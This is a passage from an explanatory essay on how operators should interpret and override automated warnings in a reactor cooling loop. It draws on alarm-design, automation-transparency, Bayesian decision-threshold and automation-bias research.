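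> Confidence: medium. 7 of the last 10 warnings like this were real.
> Automatic shutdown in about 12 minutes if the fall continues at this rate.
> Suggested: read the dial gauge at the pump, which this monitor does not use. Shut down if it confirms the fall, or if there is no reading within 5 minutes.
> Monitor working: all 14 instruments reporting, last update 20 seconds ago.

The second line gives the evidence, and the third gives the rival explanations with the reading that counts against one of them. An operator who knows that someone has just increased the cooling can then reconsider the diagnosis without starting over. A count of past warnings is easier to interpret than a score, though ten is a small sample. The time estimate is the remaining 0.6 bar divided by a fall of 0.05 bar a minute, so it will be too long if the leak grows. The suggested action includes a deadline so that the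 check is done within the time margin.

The last line should stay on the screen even when there is no warning. Otherwise, a monitor that has crashed looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

A suggested check matters because people often can't check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people reviewed exam marks that an AI had awarded. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were happier with approaches such as looking for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, and they asked for more information about its abilities and reasoning. Marking exams is very different from running a reactor, but operators would have even less time to work out for themselves where a monitor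 is likely to be wrong.

### What to hide, when to warn and how to word it

One way to shorten an alarm flood is to hide the alarms operators should expect. Langstrand and colleagues built a sorting program that marked only seven of the first 50 alarms in their simulated coolant leak as unexpected. Those seven were enough to show why the reactor had shut down and why emergency cooling had started.

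The program also made mistakes. During a routine cooldown, it marked six of nine new alarms as unexpected, although all nine were normal, which would give a crew a little extra to read. In a simulation of a broken steam line during a shutdown, it marked almost all the new alarms as unexpected but marked one as expected because that alarm had been normal earlier in the shutdown. A screen that hid expected alarms would have hidden that one, and the crew could have missed a clue.

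The same problem can arise in the cooling loop. If its pressure normally dips after a shutdown as the water cools, a filter will learn to treat the low-pressure alarm as expected, even when the cause is a leak. Moving such alarms down the list is safer than removing them, since an operator who suspects the filter can still find them. This helps only partly, because few people will read as far as the sixtieth line during a flood of alarms. Langstrand and colleagues expected the shorter list to make diagnosis easier, but these runs tested the program's labels, not a crew's diagnosis.

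Designers also have to decide how early to warn. At 0.05 bar a minute, the loop takes 20 minutes to fall from 12.0 bar to the shutdown limit. A warning after four minutes leaves 16 minutes for checking, but the drop is then only 0.2 bar and might still have a harmless cause. After 12 minutes the drop is 0.6 bar, which is much harder to dismiss, but only eight minutes remain. According to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, early alerts to drivers are more likely to turn out false because the danger may disappear, and drivers who have had a false alert are less likely to respond to the next one. Designers could address this by sending a tentative warning early and upgrading it as the evidence grows.

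Prose from a language model is easier to read than a row of numbers, but it is just as fluent when it is wrong. In the Argonne test, GPT-4's muddled account of a healthy thermocouple read as smoothly as its correct answers. It is safer for the numerical software to fill in a fixed message like the one above, and for the language model to answer questions about it afterwards.

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to keep thinking. This might work in training, but in a real emergency each piece of deliberately bad advice would use up time the crew needed to deal with the fault.

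### Alarms graded by likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm has at least three states, usually including a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with two likelihood alarms. The 44 participants, all master's students, worked in a simplified simulation of a chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an automatic system checked about six containers of finished product a minute. When the system reported a bad container, a participant had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, with no other information.

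All three systems were equally able to tell good containers from bad. Out of 100 containers, 30 were bad, and each system gave 68 warnings. They differed only in how they divided those warnings up.

| System | Signal | Share of true warnings | Warnings given | Warnings acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
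| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with the three-stage alarm than with the ordinary one, and fewer still with the four-stage alarm. The type of alarm accounted for 71% of the variation between participants in the number of wrong decisions (a partial eta squared of 0.71), which is a very large effect but not a 71% reduction in mistakes. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, where the type of alarm accounted for 22% of the variation. The number of bad containers missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

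The table shows why. With the ordinary alarm, participants ignored 30 warnings, of which about 13 would have been true. With the three-stage system, they ignored 40 yellow warnings, of which about 12 would have been true. Participants could see from the grading which warnings were more likely to be real, but they couldn't tell which of the yellow ones were. In this experiment, they lost two points for a miss and two for a needless repair. At a reactor, a missed leak could be far worse than an unnecessary check, so ignoring yellow warnings would be a much worse choice.

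Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that people treated the four-stage system almost as if it had two stages, acting on most red and amber signals and ignoring yellow. They wondered whether an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold would do as well. In a follow-up experiment with 60 students, using the same kind of task, participants missed fewer faults with this alarm than with any of the other three systems, even though it stayed silent for about seven of the 30 faults instead of one. About 69% of its alarms were true, and participants' better response to them more than made up for the faults it missed. Lowering a threshold to catch every fault may therefore lead operators to miss more of them.

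Real operators can often check a warning before responding. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, let some participants look at the raw data behind an alert. Those participants handled alerts better with both ordinary and graded alarms, but checking made them worse at their other task when the alarms were ordinary. Participants did best overall when they had graded alarms and could check them. Wiczorek and colleagues report that people with graded alarms in that earlier experiment responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, compared with about 70% of the ordinary alarms.

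Graded warnings may also help outside the laboratory plant. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving-simulator study in which graded warnings led to fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings than single-stage ones did, and drivers trusted them more. Those drivers were distracted, however, and attentive drivers might benefit less.

Real faults are much rarer than the faults in these experiments, where three containers in ten were bad. A control room may go years without a serious leak, so even a red alarm might be false most of the time, and operators might not follow it as readily as the students did.

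### Stated confidence

A monitor can also report its confidence in each piece of advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 undergraduates, who each chose uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one of two vehicles, and the participant had at most 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time. For 67 participants, it also reported on each mission whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

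Overall, stating the aid's confidence made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although participants did pay attention to it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice and took longer to decide, which cancelled the gain.

That outcome is less puzzling if low-confidence advice is still right more often than not. If it is right 60% of the time, an operator who rejects it without checking will be wrong 60% of the time. Low confidence is useful mainly as a prompt for the operator to look for more evidence. The experimenters had hoped it would lead participants to consult the aid's explanation of its advice, but fuller explanations helped no more on low-confidence missions than on the others.

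The same paper reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice when they could see the system's current confidence instead of its overall reliability. But many of them did the opposite of any low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge, with help from an aid, whether an image had more blue or orange dots. They tried a numerical rating, odds such as 39 to 1 and a percentage, but none helped people use the aid better. A better number format is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. For the cooling loop, a low-confidence leak warning would probably be more useful with the quickest independent check printed beside it.

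### Explanations

Explanations did better than confidence in the same experiment. Each participant completed 100 missions with a brief explanation and 100 with a full one. The brief version showed how the aid weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The full version also showed how the aid did its calculations, which conditions they took into account and the predicted outcome of each plan. With the full version, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. So a longer explanation doesn't have to slow people down, at least when they have 25 seconds and everything they need is on one screen.

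An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. According to the paper's review, fuller explanations made people more inclined to agree with the aid in two earlier experiments on similar tasks. Their accuracy improved, but more because they accepted good advice than because they rejected bad advice. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, fuller explanations left people less able to tell good advice from bad. An operator deciding whether to override a monitor mainly needs to spot bad advice.

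Nor can a longer explanation replace an independent indication, since it may rest on the same false readings as the diagnosis.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much explanation they saw were no more accurate than people given a fixed amount. The size of the fixed amount made no difference in that experiment either. Fuller explanations showed a benefit only when the researchers combined these results with those of their earlier work, so the benefit may be modest.

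Many of these displays follow a three-level scheme developed for military decision aids. The first level shows what the automation is trying to do, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds what it expects to happen. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the tests of this scheme and found the evidence for it unconvincing. Performance and trust sometimes improved from level to level, but the effects on people's awareness of the situation were small or absent. Different teams had also put different information at the same level, which makes their results hard to combine.

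### Two meanings of transparency

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish two nearly opposite meanings of "transparency". Seeing-into transparency means operators can see the automation's goals, inner workings, actions and effects, including how the software reached a conclusion and what it is doing to the plant. Seeing-through transparency means the automation works so smoothly in the background that operators don't notice it, much as people look through a clean window.

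Seeing-through transparency works well as long as operators can leave the automation alone. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid without telling the driver how, and saves thousands of lives a year. Boeing took the same approach with software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The flight crew manual did not mention the software. Before two fatal crashes, faulty sensors triggered it, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand. Since displaying everything would overload operators, Skraaning and colleagues suggest a middle course for AI too complex to understand fully, in which operators get a simplified reason for each decision.

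Bye uses the same two terms differently. For him, seeing-into means explaining the AI's inner workings, which he does not expect to be possible, and seeing-through means explaining its function and the reasons for its conclusions, which he thinks might be possible. In the original scheme, both would count as seeing-into. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's promise of a "transparent" monitor without knowing which meaning the vendor intends.

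The closest evidence to a real control room comes from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed crews on full-scale nuclear plant simulators (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, 2019). In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, including controllers, protections and interlocks (which block unsafe combinations of actions). In the third, the software carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed its work, but the benefit did not reappear.

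The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way it reported, so its results don't show which change caused the difference. Operators may find it easier to see at a glance that an interlock is holding a valve shut than to follow software through a procedure. An AI monitor that diagnoses a leak and recommends a shutdown is more like the procedure software than like an interlock, so the first two results are weaker support for adding explanations to such a monitor.

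## The decision to override, worked out with probabilities

An operator who gets a leak warning has to consider how likely a leak is and how bad each possible mistake would be. Given numbers for both, a short calculation shows whether to shut down, keep running or check another gauge first. A similar calculation can show when a machine should act without waiting for the operator.

### How many warnings are true

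Suppose the AI monitor on the cooling loop runs one test a day, and the loop is leaking in 1 of every 10,000 tests. When there is a leak, the monitor gives a warning 99% of the time. When there is none, it gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. A million tests would turn out, on average, like this:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No leak | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

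Of the 1,099 warnings, 99 (9%) are true. The monitor is rarely wrong, but leaks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces about ten false warnings for each true one.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the fraction of tests in which there is a leak, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of true warnings is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

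Better detection barely changes the result. A monitor that caught every leak would give one more true warning in a million tests, and the share of warnings that are true would still be 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 50%, and so would a tenfold increase in leaks. Operators should therefore take a warning more seriously when leaks are more common, such as just after maintenance.

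Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators learn from experience roughly what share of warnings are true, even though they can't observe the detection and false-alarm rates behind it. That is plausible where alarms go off every day. But on this loop, a false warning would come about every three years and a true one about every 28 years. Many operators would never see a true one, so they would have to rely on the calculation.

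### The threshold for shutting down

Let *p* be the probability of a leak, given everything the operators know. Let *C* be the cost of a needless shutdown, and *L* the loss from ignoring a real leak. If the operators shut down, they pay *C* only when there was no leak, so the average cost over many such decisions is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If they keep running, they pay *L* only when the leak is real, so the average cost is *p* × *L*. Shutting down is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

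*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. After the warning, *p* is 9%, far above that. The expected loss is 90*C* if the plant keeps running and 0.91*C* if it shuts down, so the operators should shut it down, even though ten out of eleven such shutdowns will be needless. If *L* is only 5 times *C*, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The same warning then isn't enough by itself to justify a shutdown, because the expected loss from running is 0.45*C*, while the expected loss from shutting down is still 0.91*C*.

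Doctors reason in the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. The same doctor would want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on a lung.

The rule assumes that the crew has only two choices, although a real crew might also reduce power while it investigates. It also assumes that shutting down is a complete remedy, so *L* is the whole difference between stopping in time and continuing to run with a leak. *C* must include the wear and risk of a restart as well as lost production. The rule minimises average cost, which may not satisfy an owner who could not survive a single bad outcome.

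*L* is also lower than the cost of the worst accident when the automatic protection system is working, because that system may still stop the process if the operators ignore the leak. Suppose the accident would cost a million times as much as a needless shutdown, and the protection system fails once in a thousand times. Then *L* is about 1,000 times *C*. If the protection system is out of service, *L* rises to a million times *C*, and the threshold for shutting down drops from 0.1% to 0.0001%. Operators should therefore be much readier to shut down on a doubtful warning when they know the protection system is out of service.

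### When to check first

Operators can usually check a warning against other evidence before deciding whether to obey or ignore it. Suppose the loop has an independent gauge that is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. Bayes' rule applies again, with the 9% from the warning as the new starting point. *p* rises to 65% if the gauge shows a leak and falls to 0.5% if it doesn't.

When *L* is 1,000 times *C*, both results are above the 0.1% threshold. The operators should shut down whatever the gauge shows, so reading it only delays the shutdown. A gauge of this kind would change the decision only if it were right more than 99% of the time. When *L* is 5 times *C*, the two results fall on either side of the 17% threshold, so the decision depends on the reading. Without the check, the best choice is to keep running, at an average cost of 0.45*C*. Acting on the gauge lowers that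 to 0.07*C*, so the check is worth making if it costs less than 0.38*C*.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, set out this reasoning for medical tests. They replaced the single threshold with two. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is useful only in between. For the gauge on the cooling loop, if reading it costs nothing and takes no time, the thresholds are:

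| Action | If *L* is 1,000 times *C* | If *L* is 5 times *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running without checking | *p* below 0.005% | *p* below 1% |
| Check, then follow the gauge | *p* from 0.005% to 1.9% | *p* from 1% to 79% |
| Shut down without checking | *p* above 1.9% | *p* above 79% |

So a high potential loss makes checking worthwhile for much weaker suspicions, such as a slightly odd reading with no warning from the monitor, and pointless for stronger ones.

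In practice a check takes time, and a leak may do its damage while someone walks to the gauge. Delay matters most when the warning alone would justify a shutdown but a normal gauge reading would reverse the decision. Suppose *L* is 100 times *C*, which puts the threshold at 1%. The average loss from shutting down at once is 0.91*C*. Checking first would reduce that to 0.50*C* if it took no time, because it would prevent most of the needless shutdowns. But if even 5% of leaks did their damage during the check, the extra loss would be about 0.4*C*, which would cancel the advantage of checking.

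When *L* is 5 times *C*, the same delay hardly matters, because the operators would otherwise keep the plant running and the leak would continue anyway. Operators should therefore consider what they would do without a check before spending time on one. They lose little by checking if they would otherwise carry on as normal, but if they would otherwise shut down, they should check first only when the time margin is comfortable.

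### A second look at the same sensor

Checking the same sensor again is quicker than walking to another gauge, but it usually provides far less evidence. If every false alarm came from random noise, a second warning on a repeat test would raise *p* from 9% to 99%, because noise would rarely cause two false alarms in a row. But a false alarm may also come from a drifting gauge or a blocked pipe leading to it, and then the second test will fail in the same way as the first.

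Suppose nine in ten false alarms have a lasting cause of this kind. After a false first warning, the chance of a second is about 90%, compared with 99% if there is a real leak. Because the second warning is almost as likely without a leak as with one, it raises *p* only from 9% to 10%. Confirmation from the independent gauge, which is wrong one time in twenty, would instead raise *p* from 9% to 65%.

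An operator who watches the same low reading for five minutes can rule out a momentary flicker, but learns almost nothing about whether the gauge is working, which was the original doubt. The operator may still feel steadily surer of a leak. The same problem arises when an operator asks a language model to reconsider its diagnosis using the same data, or checks a second gauge that shares a power supply or a calibration error with the first.

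### Warning the operator or acting automatically

In the examples so far, the operators have always responded in time. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses examples from driving to examine what happens when they may not. In the first, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind has not yet reacted. A computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

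The computer has to get two things right: that the situation is unsafe, and that the driver isn't braking. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that it makes errors in these two judgements independently, so the probabilities multiply. A warning prevents the accident with probability

(detects the danger) × (notices that the driver isn't braking) × (driver responds in time)

Automatic braking needs only the first two factors, because the model assumes that the brakes always work when the computer applies them. The paper gives formulas without values, so the values in this example are invented. If the computer detects 95% of dangers and notices 98% of failures to brake, and 80% of drivers respond in time, a warning prevents 74% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%. As long as some drivers fail to respond, automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning, however well the computer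 performs.

Both designs also produce false alarms. If the computer mistakes 1% of safe situations for dangerous ones, either design intervenes wrongly in about 1% of the safe situations where the driver isn't braking. A needless warning is mostly annoying, but needless hard braking could lead to a rear-end collision.

The computer would make fewer of these errors if it waited longer and collected more data before judging the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a warning system can't wait long, since the driver needs time to react, but an automatic system can wait until almost the last moment. Similarly, a cooling loop monitor with the power to shut down could wait for stronger evidence than one that has to leave the crew ten minutes to think.

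Automatic action prevents more accidents in the model, but this isn't enough to make it the better choice, because the model leaves out how much harm or benefit each outcome brings. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion that includes this. It compares the average result of leaving a failure to a person with that of leaving it to automation. The comparison requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the probability of a failure.

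In the million cooling-loop tests above, a monitor that shuts down the plant on every warning stops 99 leaks and causes 1,000 needless shutdowns. Suppose that operators who receive the same warnings check them first, shut down in time for 80% of the true ones, and shut down for 5% of the false ones. They stop about 79 leaks and cause about 50 needless shutdowns. The automatic system stops about 20 more leaks but causes 950 more needless shutdowns. Its average cost is lower if *L* is more than about 48 times *C*.

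That figure depends heavily on how often operators respond in time and how well they weed out false warnings, both of which someone could measure. If operators shut down in time for 95% of the true warnings instead of 80%, the automatic system stops only five more leaks than they do, and *L* would have to be about 190 times *C*.

### Hard and soft protection

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second example, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer has to prevent the lane change, either by warning the driver or by resisting in one of two ways. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes.

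Suppose the computer detects 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of the approaching cars. Hard protection then prevents 86% of the collisions. Soft protection and warnings prevent fewer, because some drivers will go ahead anyway. If 85% give up when the wheel stiffens and 70% when they hear a warning, soft protection prevents 73% of the collisions and warnings prevent 60%. If the computer also wrongly classifies 5% of safe lane changes as dangerous, it will interfere with about 4.5% of them under any of the three designs, but only hard protection will stop the driver from going ahead.

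The nearest equivalent in a control room is an operator who tries to turn off emergency cooling that started automatically. Hard protection would be a switch that doesn't work while the pressure is low. Soft protection might be a switch the operator has to hold down for ten seconds, or one that needs a second person's agreement. The threshold rule applies again, but *C* is now the harm from blocking a correct override. If needless cooling does little harm, *C* is small and hard protection is easy to justify. If needless cooling could damage the plant, or if the monitor may be reading false data, it matters more that the operator can still override.

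Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. They suggest that people may welcome a machine that acts when they have failed to, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer never made a mistake in those experiments, so the drivers' reluctance did not come from seeing it fail.

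### Who should decide after a plant alarm

Before turning to cars, Inagaki analysed whether the operator or the computer should be responsible for responding to an alarm in a large plant, in *Situation-adaptive degree of automation for system safety* (1993). His model allowed for operators who distrust the alarm system, operators who misunderstand the situation, and differences in how the plant behaves after a fault. He proved that no fixed division of responsibility is best in every situation, and gave criteria for choosing the degree of automation. He reached the same conclusion in a second analysis, *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), and rejected the principle that a human must always be in control.

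The result is easier to follow in his example of an aircraft taking off, which *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes in more detail. An alert indicates that an engine has failed. The pilot should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge whether it is right, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

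Inagaki compared the expected losses of letting the pilot or the computer decide once the alert has sounded. When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should decide, since there is still time to judge the situation. When it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, because even a useful judgement from the pilot may come too late. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

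The message "Engine failure" adds to the pilot's difficulty because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki showed that if pilots are always to make the decision, the display has to support the choice directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort". In later experiments, he and his colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with authority switching between pilot and computer. These findings support putting the suggested action in the cooling loop's warning, but they also suggest that clear wording cannot make up for too little time.

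Inagaki also reports a simulation closer to the cooling loop. In some reactors, a broken tube in a steam generator lets water leak from the reactor's cooling circuit into the separate circuit that carries steam. He and his colleagues modelled one step of the emergency procedure, shutting off the flow in a particular pipe, with three ways of sharing the work between the computer and the operator. The computer could wait for the operator's approval, act unless the operator vetoed it within a limited time, or act and then inform the operator. The step was finished soonest on average when the operator had a veto, but the operator's mental workload was lowest when the computer acted first and informed them afterward.

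A timed veto suits the intermediate cases, where the warning justifies a shutdown but a check could still reverse that decision. The machine defaults to the safe state, and operators can use the time to read an independent gauge. If nobody can reach the gauge in time, the plant shuts down anyway. The designer must set the length of the veto period by weighing the value of the check against the damage a leak could do while the machine waits. The computer model used assumed reliabilities and covered a single step in which everyone already knew what needed doing, so it provides no evidence about whether operators would veto the right actions.

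Changing who is in charge adds a risk, because operators have to know at every moment whether the machine will act. Inagaki warns that they may be surprised if the machine takes over under slightly different conditions than they expected. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) raise a similar concern about nuclear plants in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*: automating computerised procedures could significantly affect safety by changing how operators perform. A crew that wrongly believes the computer will shut down the reactor may wait too long to do it themselves.

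Better alarm design can sometimes ease the trade-off between needless and missed shutdowns. Wang and Inagaki (1993), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Alarm Subsystems with Different Types of Human Interface*, compared alarms that announce a fault with displays that announce that the plant is safe. A failed fault alarm stays silent, just as it would if the plant were healthy, but a failed safety display goes blank, which a cautious crew can treat as a reason to shut down. They proved that the right combination of display and shutdown policy can minimise both kinds of error at the same time.

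### Probabilities in an unfamiliar event

The calculations so far assume known error rates, but nobody knows the error rates in an unfamiliar event. The 99% and 0.1% figures would come from tests on faults that someone had recorded or imagined. If unusual operating conditions raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% without anyone noticing, the share of warnings that are true would fall from 9% to 1%.

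If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, this makes no difference, because 1% is still ten times the threshold. But it matters if *L* is only 5 times *C*. Even after the independent gauge has shown a leak, *p* is now only 16%, just under the 17% threshold, so operators who believed the old error rate would shut down when they should keep running. The calculation therefore becomes less dependable as the losses from ignoring a leak and from shutting down needlessly get closer in size.

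A silent monitor creates the opposite problem. Suppose the operators put the probability of a leak at 5%, perhaps because someone has seen water on the floor, but the monitor reports nothing. If it detects 99% of leaks, its silence lowers *p* to 0.05%, and the operators should keep running even if *L* is 1,000 times *C*. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect this kind of leak, *p* is still about 0.6%, and they should shut down.

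One response is to use a range instead of an exact probability. *Evidential Theoretic Revision of Beliefs under a Mixed Strategy for Safety-Control* (Itoh and Inagaki, 1998) does this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a person leave part of their belief uncommitted. For example, the evidence might give 5% support to a leak and 70% to a healthy loop, with the other 25% undecided. The probability of a leak is then between 5% and 30%. If the threshold for shutting down is 0.1%, the operators should shut down, because the whole range is above it. If the threshold is 17%, the range falls on both sides of it, so the evidence doesn't determine whether they should shut down.

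Breaking the tie then requires a policy. Itoh and Inagaki distinguish a fault-warning policy, which stops the plant when the evidence points to a fault, from a safety-preservation policy, which keeps it running only while the evidence shows that it is safe. In the example, the plant would continue under the first policy because of the 5% and stop under the second because of the 30%. Itoh and Inagaki also found that the best way to combine evidence depends on the policy and on what the evidence turns out to be, so an emergency procedure cannot specify it in advance, even though such procedures are meant to settle choices like this.

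The independent gauge example also simplifies the evidence by treating the reading as either "leak" or "no leak", when a real gauge shows how far the pressure has fallen. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that reducing a graded medical test to yes or no makes testing look less useful than it is, so doctors who rely on the usual thresholds will test too little.

This affects the case where *L* is 1,000 times *C* and checking seemed pointless. Suppose a real leak would have lowered the pressure by 0.4 bar and the gauge's noise is 0.1 bar. If the gauge reads exactly normal, the odds of a leak fall by a factor of about 3,000 and *p* drops from 9% to about 0.003%, which would justify keeping the plant running. A reading 0.1 bar low would leave *p* at about 0.2%, which would still justify shutting down. But a gauge can also stick at its normal reading. If one in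 a hundred does, a normal reading leaves *p* at about 0.1%, right at the threshold. Whether a check can overturn the warning then depends on how often gauges stick, which the crew probably won't know.

### Disputed costs

*C* and *L* are harder to agree on than the probabilities. The owner pays for lost production, while workers and neighbours bear much of the risk of an accident, and people disagree about how to weigh injuries against money. Medicine has not solved this problem either. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, researchers have tried several times to measure the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile, but have not agreed on the best method. The threshold also depends on the patient's condition and on how heavily each doctor or patient weighs the risks.

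People who disagree about the ratio of *L* to *C* may still agree about whether to shut down. When *p* is 9%, shutting down is the better choice if *L* is more than about 10 times *C*. After an independent gauge shows no leak, *L* would have to be more than about 190 times *C*. An engineer who puts the ratio at 300 and a manager who puts it at 5,000 should both shut down in either case. If the manager puts it at 50, they would disagree only after a normal gauge reading. The plant's staff can resolve that disagreement before an emergency and write the answer into a procedure.

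Minimising expected loss is a choice. Itoh and Inagaki (1997) proved in *Optimization of Belief Revision for Safety-control of a Large-complex Plant* that the way of revising beliefs that best protects a plant does not always minimise its expected loss. A regulator might reasonably prefer the safer rule, and an owner the one with the lower expected loss, even if they agree on all the probabilities and losses.

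### From cars to control rooms

Inagaki and Sheridan's argument for automatic action is strongest when there is little time to act, and driving is an extreme case. A driver may have a second or two to brake, while a crew watching a slow leak may have ten minutes and several people to help. Braking is also simple and nearly always safe when a collision is close. In a plant, the safe action may depend on the diagnosis, and acting on a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse.

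Plants also already have an automatic protection system, which has authority to act when a few well-understood limits are reached. The choice is therefore whether to also let an AI monitor act earlier, on weaker evidence. The protection system would have stopped most of the same leaks a little later. If that system is sound, the monitor's benefit is smaller than the driving example suggests, but it would still cause needless shutdowns. The benefit is greater for faults that the protection system doesn't measure, but the plant has less experience with those faults on which to judge the monitor.

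A person's approval is also a weaker safeguard in a control room than in a car, where the driver can see the road even when the computer misjudges the traffic. Operators mostly depend on the same instruments as the monitor, so a reading that misleads the monitor may mislead them too unless they have an independent indication.

Inagaki and Sheridan's model treats the driver's chance of responding to a warning as a fixed number. They acknowledge that false warnings can lead drivers to distrust the system, and Inagaki's plant models included distrust from the start. If false warnings reduced the operators' response to true ones from 80% to 50%, automatic shutdown would stop about 50 more leaks than the operators would in the million tests, rather than 20 more, and it would have the lower expected loss once *L* was more than about 19 times *C*. False alarms are a reason not to let a machine act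 on its own, but they can also strengthen the case for automatic shutdown by making operators less likely to respond to true warnings. Only experiments with people can establish how far real operators depart from the threshold rule.

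## Experiments in which the machine is wrong and time is short

The threshold rule assumes that operators treat a warning as evidence and weigh it against other information. Researchers test this by giving people an automated aid that works properly most of the time, planting mistakes in it and counting how many people notice. Usually the aid either fails to report a problem or gives advice that the other instruments contradict. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with the aid in either case, by missing the problem it didn't report or by following its wrong advice.

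### Missed events and wrong instructions

Much of the early work came from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a simple desktop flight simulation. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into the red, they had ten seconds to press the right button. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid might fail in either way, and that the gauges and map were always right.

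The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student resisted all six. Overestimating the aid doesn't explain these mistakes, since on average the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but doubting the aid clearly wasn't enough to prevent them.

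The aid still improved the students' overall score, from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. On the 88 events it handled properly, students with the aid got about 83 right and students without it about 72. On the remaining 12, students with the aid got fewer than 6 right and students without it nearly all 12. If mistakes on those 12 events had counted twice as much as mistakes on the others, the students would have scored better without the aid. In a plant, the events a monitor handles badly are likely to include the unfamiliar ones, where mistakes may be far more than twice as serious.

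A control room usually has more than one person, so Skitka ran a similar experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither the partner nor the prompt made a significant difference. However, the partner also had multiplication problems to do, and a trained crew divides its work more carefully than two students who have just met.

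We can't tell from these results whether people fail to look at the gauges or look at them but believe the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by describing situations on paper, so that nobody had to look for the evidence. In one study, 61 students imagined they were supervising a nuclear reactor. For some, the computer called for an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and for the others it was the other way round. The students knew whether each source was right 80% or 90% of the time.

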